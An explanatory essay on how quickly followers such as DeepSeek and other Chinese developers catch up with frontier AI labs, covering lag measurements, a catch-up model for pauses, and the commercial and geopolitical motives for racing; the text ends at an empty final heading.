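# Why frontier AI developers are quickly followed, and whether policy can change it

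## Frontier developers, their followers, and the question of policy

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. When one company reaches a new level, others usually get there within months, and the leaders cite these followers as the reason they cannot slow down, even for safety. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed remedies such as limits on copying and chip sales, agreements between companies, domestic laws and treaties. What these remedies can achieve depends on how followers catch up, and one case from 2024 and 2025 shows most of the features of that process.

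### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, its first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI showed that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It described the training method only in general terms, as large-scale reinforcement learning, and did not publish the details. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

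Customers could use a weaker early version that day, o1-preview, which solved about 45% of the same problems. The frontier, meaning the highest level any developer has reached, was thus already well above the public frontier, which counts only released models. The public frontier can also lag by months. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

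Ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024), a company in Hangzhou, China, put a preview of its own reasoning model online and reported that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. One forum user, who posted about it under the title *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think. The full model, R1, came out on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek (2025) advertised it as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

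| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics, % solved | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems, % solved | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces | programming contests, rating | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions, % correct | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical programming tasks, % correct | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts, % correct | 47.0 | 30.1 |

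R1 had caught up in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer, but was still behind elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own set of tests from that period and found R1 12.1 points behind at first. By their measure, DeepSeek closed the gap only with a revised R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. They add that nobody really used the original R1 for economically valuable work. DeepSeek therefore caught up in ten weeks, four months or eight and a half months, depending on how one defines catching up.

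The news site The Decoder noted that OpenAI had already introduced o3, the successor to o1, by the time R1 appeared. But a follower can hurt a leader without overtaking it, for example by charging less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the same amount from R1.

People often confuse three measures of how far a follower is behind the leader. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on some scale at one date, such as the 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond in the table. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. In the findings that the research institute Epoch AI has published since October 2025, listed in its *Open-weight models*, this lag is roughly three to seven months for models that anyone can download. Catch-up time is how long the follower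 would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing today. It can be shorter than the calendar lag, since the follower knows which approach works, or longer, if the follower has fewer chips.

### How developers build and release a frontier model

Developing a frontier model takes compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run it), algorithms, data and skilled people. A company short of one input can partly make up for it with another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute matters most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs. Skilled people are also expensive, but the gap between developers is smaller. By Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers earn around $350,000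 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books. This gave it broad knowledge that it could not yet apply reliably, and it solved 15.6% of the AIME problems at the start of its reasoning training.

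Later training turns such a base into a useful product. Developers usually show the model worked examples first and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeded. DeepSeek's procedure is unusually well documented. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program compares each with the known solution, or runs the code if the question asks for code, and assigns a reward *r*. The procedure then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

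*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, so the questions must be hard but not too hard for the model. After 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, an experimental version called R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems without any human having shown it how to reason through them.

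Guo and colleagues estimate that all the later training, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the base model, without which the method would have achieved little. Still, it suggests why a follower can move fast. DeepSeek already had an expensive base model when OpenAI showed that comparatively cheap further training could transform one. Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was about a tenth of o1's, though it calls its o1 figure speculative.

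The last step is release. OpenAI offered o1 through ChatGPT and through a paid interface, or API, which lets other companies' software send questions to the model and receive answers. The model stays on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI can change or withdraw it. DeepSeek also ran a paid API, but it published R1's weights as well, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model, under a licence that lets anyone run, modify and sell it. A model released this way is called open-weight, and its developer cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. An API reveals less, but a rival can still collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

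### The field in late 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead most broad comparisons, with Google close behind or level. The positions shift from week to week. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and the two companies held the first five places. Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported 61 points for Google's newest model, more than October's leader had scored. It ranked third, behind OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

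Whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead depends on the test. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) gives both companies the same model score, 174. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but call it bad at software engineering.

The order is different on Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news portal, reports that for 16 to 22 November Google held the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came 22nd but was only 39 points below the top. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader to Kimi K3 about 56 times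 in 100. Arena measures what people like to read, which is a poor guide to who could automate a laboratory, so the harder tests deserve more weight in policy.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) listed four top models, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 32. Not all Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, is moving towards closed releases.

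### Competition and racing, companies and states

Much of this activity is ordinary competition. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Google's model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost, and Artificial Analysis found it about 17% cheaper per task than its predecessor. This benefits customers and is no particular reason for alarm.

Racing is narrower than competing. It means developing faster than one would choose if rivals were sure to keep the same pace. A company that cuts its prices in the week of a rival's launch is competing, but it is racing if it skips three weeks of safety tests that it would have run had the rival been sure to wait. Because the definition depends on what a developer would do under other conditions, release dates alone cannot show whether developers are racing. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic between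 them released a model every 51 days on average in the most recent period, compared with every 120 and every 213 days in the two periods before. Fear of a rival would produce that acceleration, but so would better tools and more chips. Developers may also have different goals. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may settle for models that are somewhat weaker and much cheaper, in which case they are following the frontier without trying to lead it.

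The effect of a policy also depends on who is chasing whom. A company competes with particular rivals for customers, investors and staff, and those rivals may well be in the same country. Google is a follower of Anthropic and OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Epoch AI, Baidu cited DeepSeek, a fellow Chinese company, as a motive for giving up its commitment to closed models. A state as such has no stake in whether Google passes OpenAI or DeepSeek passes Baidu. It compares its own developers as a group with another country's, and it has tools that no company has, such as export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips or chip-making machines to named countries. DeepSeek's R1 mattered in both rivalries, as a cheaper competitor to OpenAI and as a sign to Washington of how close China had come. A domestic law could restrain the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI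 without affecting the one between the United States and China.

### What "reversing" the pattern could mean

People who want to reverse this pattern may want the followers to arrive later, the whole field to move more slowly, or developers to gain less from being fast. To see how far these aims can diverge, suppose the leader gains 12 points a year on some capability scale, and a follower moves at the same speed 4 points behind. The follower's lag is therefore four months.

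A policy that lengthens the followers' delay might hold this follower back until it trails by 12 points, or one year. The frontier still rises by 12 points a year, so any dangers that come with each new level arrive on the same date as before. The leader gains the option to pause for some months without losing first place.

Slowing the whole field requires a common rule, one that limits every developer at once. Supporters of such a rule often want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the frontier rises by 6 points a year and the follower stays 4 points behind. The calendar lag eventually grows to eight months because those 4 points take twice as long to cover. A longer lag therefore doesn't prove that followers have fallen further behind in capability.

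Removing the reward for speed means changing what a developer gains by being first or loses by being second. If buyers, investors and governments treated a developer that arrived six months later with better safety evidence as well as they treat the first, companies would have less reason to cut their tests short. Such a policy would not limit how fast developers move, so any slowing would come from their own choices, and the gap between leader and follower might not change.

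American export controls on chips are an example of a policy that can serve one of these aims but not the others. Epoch AI expects that the controls, together with China's lag in making its own chips, could widen the gap in compute, and therefore in capability, over the next few years, although smuggling and renting chips abroad work against this. Followers may well arrive later as a result. But the controls do nothing to slow American companies, which are building data centres on a scale that Epoch AI puts above the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. If anything, the controls make it more profitable to be first, because a lead is worth more when rivals need longer to close it.

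## How far behind the followers are

Estimates published since October 2025 put the followers three to ten months behind. The range is partly due to real disagreement and partly due to the estimates comparing different things. For example, an estimate may cover all open-weight models or a single Chinese one, use public or private tests, and measure hacking or general ability.

The capability gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time can also move in different directions. Suppose a leader releases a model six points better than its last. The gap grows by six points, but the lag doesn't change, because the leader passed the follower's current level on the same date as before. If the follower then rents twice as many chips, its catch-up time falls at once, but the gap and the lag don't change until it has trained a model on those chips. Nobody can observe a catch-up time unless a leader stops,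 so the published measurements are all gaps or lags.

### The published measurements

Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models on hacking skills alone, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers open-weight models up to June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields, including cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The Decoder reports the result in *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

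| Measured by | Follower and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | best open-weight models, ECI | 3.5 on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open-weight models, ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, models from spring and summer 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
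| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, a version of the ECI for hacking | 6 to 7 |

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months in the first two rows means little, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months and the gap varied widely around the average. For a few weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

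AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The second is a simulated network that the model must break into without help. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier when it was released. AISI trusts the simulated networks less because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track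 of a long task. The longer lag still matters for judging the risk of real attacks, since those are long too.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short hacking tasks, more than seven months behind on long ones, and about eight months behind across CAISI's five fields. Even for one model, the lag depends on what is tested, so a single number for "how far behind China is" leaves out this variation.

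It is harder to say whether the lag in hacking is shrinking. AISI measured a fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests, so it can't confirm or refute AISI's trend. AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skills and strip out its safeguards.

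American followers can be much closer than any of these. In the scores Epoch AI published in May, Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, has 155.1 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months earlier, has 155.3.

### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI's two results for early 2026, a gap of eight points on the ECI and a lag of four months, look inconsistent. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an eight-point gain takes about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

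Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

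Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April with a score of 151.6. It had passed GPT-5, from August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025. But Kimi's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so the two-point shortfall is weak evidence that it was behind. Epoch AI's rule resolves such uncertainty in the follower's favour. When Epoch AI instead required the follower's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

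That leaves a difference of one month, which is about what one would expect from applying an average pace to a frontier that moves in jumps. Faster progress in 2026 doesn't explain it, because the acceleration came too late. Between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in late April, the top score rose from 153.5 to 159.4, or about 14 points a year. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reached 174, a gain of almost 15 points in under seven months, or more than 25 a year. At that pace, eight points take less than four months. A follower that stayed eight points behind throughout 2026 would therefore have seen its lag in months shrink by nearly half.

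A gap can also look small because of the scale used to measure it. According to Fortune (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 39 points on Arena in March 2026, or 2.7%. The percentage is meaningless because such ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any prediction of which answer voters prefer. Voters only slightly preferred the American model, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four to six months for open-weight models over the same period.

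### Public tests and unreleased models

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. One is that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. A developer can raise a model's score on a well-known test by training it on problems written to closely resemble the test's questions, but the model may become no better at anything else. This is harder with a private test, whose questions the developer has never seen.

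In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 lagged closed models by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report had suggested.

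The private figure also has two weaknesses that would exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often send them to an outside host instead of the Chinese developer, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. In at least two cases, developers of closed models had some access to the questions on supposedly private tests. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference of about four months between the public and private figures, and practical experience suggests that public scores make the followers look better than they are. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

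The same comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models are catching up faster, but the two trends can both be real, because their study measures the time taken to match the first model of an era rather than the lag behind the current frontier. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each begun by a closed model, and find that open-weight models took about half as long to match that model in each era as in the one before. In the current era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 caught up in 4.8 months. By then Anthropic had released two further versions of Opus, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later.

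Epoch AI's other reason is that leading companies do not always release their best models. Suppose the leader holds each model back for some months and the follower does too. The lag between their best models, released or not, is then:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos had a delay of about 114 days between the end of training and release, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026 and counting until Fable came out. If a follower's releases come six months after the leader's, and the follower releases its models one month after training ends, a delay of just under four months for the leader makes the true lag almost nine months. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well. But the true lag is longer than the public one whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does,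 which seems likely when the leader tests more.

The evidence suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to ten months in general ability, rather than the more familiar three or four. For hacking, it better supports a lag of four to seven months.

### The nine-month warning of November 2026

In late November, the headline of a news analysis by Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, gave a larger figure, warning that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". This is a forecast, so it shouldn't go in a table with the measurements above. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had already put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

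The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Zhipu had missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad.

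A longer interval between releases increases a follower's average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. The lag is shortest on release day and grows by roughly a month every month until the next release. The average lag is therefore about three months longer than the release-day lag if releases come every six months, and about six months longer if they come every twelve. Doubling the interval would raise Moonshot's average lag by about three months, from six to nine.

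### What would happen if the leader stopped

A leader that is considering a pause needs to know how long it would stay ahead, and today's lag does not answer that. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economics paper on agreements to pause AI, models the question with an equation for the follower's progress:

follower's monthly progress = *a* + δ × *G*

Here *a* is what the follower achieves through its own research, *G* is the remaining capability gap, and δ is the fraction of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets δ at 0.106.

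A follower with no research of its own (*a* = 0) closes the remaining gap at a rate of 10.6% a month. If the leader has halted, the follower closes half the gap in about 6.5 months and still has 28% left after a year. It never closes the gap completely, because it has less left to learn as the gap shrinks and so learns more slowly.

With some research of its own, the follower does arrive. If *a* is constant, the catch-up time is

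*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

The ratio δ*G*/*a* compares what the follower learns from the leader with what it discovers itself. If the follower learns almost nothing from the leader, the catch-up time equals the lag, so a leader six months ahead can stop for six months before the follower catches up. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer catching up takes, because its main source of progress shrinks once the leader stops. In Gan's full calibration, where research also speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

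The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose δ and *a* to fit them. The calibration implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, but nobody has measured that share, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the simpler version with constant *a*, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

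In this model, a leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, that research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to just under 1% without being overtaken. At 0.5%, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down reduces its safety margin, because a smaller gap takes less time to close.

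Computing power matters just as much. A follower that is six months behind but has as much of it as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. And if both sides pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the three measures come apart completely. After two years of such a pause the capability gap is unchanged, and the calendar lag has grown from six months to 30, since neither side has moved. But the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74, because a follower that broke the pause would have far more chips to do it with. (How this affects an agreement between states is a separate question.)

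The argument that the lag under a slowdown matters more than today's lag does not depend on Gan's numbers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the most important question is how large the gap between the United States and China would be if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation.

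This division is useful, but it does not match the two terms of Gan's equation. Smuggled chips come from the United States but keep working when American companies pause, so they belong in the same term as the follower's own research. The gains from distilling American models, however, run out as the follower approaches their level. A pause would therefore slow a follower that relies on distillation much more than one that relies on smuggling, even if both are six months behind today.

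The evidence on which kind of follower the Chinese companies are is limited and mixed. One source told The Business Times that GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because of better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Zhipu depends on American models. In the same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design of its own made the model perform like ones three or four times that size.

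## Why companies and states keep chasing the frontier

Catching up is expensive, and the leader's next release can put a follower behind again within weeks. Followers still try because being near the frontier brings customers and capital, even to a developer that never leads.

### Customers who can switch

Most business customers reach a model through an API, so changing models can mean little more than sending the same requests to a different address. Many use several models at once. Airbnb uses 13, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Many customers also don't need the best model. Curt Meinhold, an American technology executive who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, told The Journal that he and most other users just need "something good enough".

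The price of a given capability can fall very fast, as it did when DeepSeek undercut o1 with R1. A leader that stops improving must then cut its prices or lose customers. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need a lasting edge in performance to keep their revenue growing. Anthropic faced some of this pressure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and that price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million. That is under 4% of the quarter's $17 billion in revenue, so the price pressure was modest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

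The best evidence that a cheaper follower can win customers comes from a seven-month congressional investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published it on 20 November. They found that companies choose these models for their cost, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them, and that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

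IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot.

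But Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing. They downloaded the weights and pay whoever supplies the computers. So a follower can take business from the leaders without earning any revenue from it.

The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because customers who can easily stop using OpenAI's models can also stop using Alibaba's. DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one model that is embedded in a larger system, but says it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

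### What investors pay for

Investors value the followers far more highly than their sales would suggest. The table gives estimates by the American research firm Rhodium Group, taken from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), which cites CNBC. Annualised revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Company | Annualised revenue, September 2026 ($ billion) | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
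|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 |
| ByteDance (AI models) | 4 | – |
| Alibaba (AI models) | 2.4 | – |
| Zhipu | 1.8 | – |
| Moonshot | 1 | 50 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 163 |

The timing of Moonshot's fundraising is better evidence that investors are paying for closeness to the frontier than a high multiple, which any young company with small sales and high hopes will have. In July, just after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was closing a round at a valuation of $31.5 billion and already preparing another at up to $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*). DeepSeek took its first outside money in June, raising $7.4 billion. Egypt Independent reported that Zhipu and MiniMax raised $560 million and $620 million, respectively, on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January.

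The leaders raise much more. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), so investor demand has some limit. Revenue has grown quickly enough to sustain most of that demand. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two leaders' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

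Raising money for the chase then gives companies a reason to continue it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was $81 billion. By Parekh's count, OpenAI has committed about $750 billion and has annualised revenue of about $70 billion. Neither company can meet these commitments by selling today's models at falling prices. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems improve their own successors.

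### Why developers give their weights away, and why some stop

Publishing a model's weights can let customers use it without paying its developer, so it makes more sense for a company that can recover the cost of training from another business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a free model costs it few sales and makes it harder for OpenAI to charge high prices. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, whoever trained them. A cloud company such as Alibaba can hope that people who like its free model, Qwen, will rent its servers to run it, though some users, such as Airbnb, run Qwen on American servers instead.

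A company can also gain from what outsiders do with its model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that the wider AI community would help improve Meta's models, as Epoch AI recounts. Chinese developers have a further reason to release open weights. Many foreign companies would refuse to send customer data to a server in China, but they can run an open-weight model on servers elsewhere. Open weights also let a new company become known quickly, although Moonshot got little publicity at first from Composer 2, because the public didn't know it was built on Moonshot's model until an independent developer identified the base model.

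The Chinese government encourages companies to release open models. The House chairs quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), open models also make it cheap to use AI in Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and this use produces real-world data for further development.

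These reasons weaken once a developer has a model that people would pay for. Meta considered dropping its open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model, and by April 2026 it was reportedly preparing a closed successor, with open versions to follow "eventually". The House chairs found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. But a developer can close only its future models, which must then compete with its old ones that are still available for free.

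### Security, prestige and dependence

Governments may have reasons to support followers that would lose money as ordinary businesses. One is the fear that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that this prospect could create a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. The fear need not be well founded to have this effect. A government that sees even a small chance of such dominance may consider a few billion dollars a year a cheap precaution.

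A more immediate concern is dependence on foreign suppliers, who can cut off access to an API. DeepSeek already had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China. The problem is worse for an army. One Chinese military project called for models from four domestic developers to run on an offline network, which rules out any American model offered only as an online service. American politicians have the same worry about Chinese models. A bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

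The State Council's directive on "international influence" suggests that prestige also matters, though this motive is hard to separate from the wish for export markets. State money can also bring control. When DeepSeek first raised outside funds, commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, while a state-backed AI fund got voting rights and no lock-up, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026).

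None of this requires a state to aim for the very top. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China could become much more productive by using AI in its leading industries, even if its best models lag. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, and talk less about human-level AI, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's approach so far is closer to what *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) calls "fast following".

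### Researchers and the language of a race

Companies also chase the frontier because they need to attract researchers, who can choose where to work. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that, anecdotally, Chinese researchers see the United States as the most desirable place to work. DeepSeek reportedly raised outside money partly to keep its staff, and offered them stock options while rivals tried to hire them away. A desire for status or for money could explain these facts equally well. Researchers who want to run large experiments also need an employer with many chips. Whatever researchers' motives, a company that announces it will no longer try to match the best models risks losing the people it would need if it later decided to try again.

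Politicians describe AI development as a race with one winner. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Zuckerberg has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Companies that want lighter regulation or help against foreign competitors benefit from such language, so it is weak evidence of what the other side is doing. But it can still affect what the other side does. If officials in Beijing believe Washington's stated aim of winning, they have more reason to compete in the race that Washington assumes is already under way.

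### "Someone else will build it anyway"

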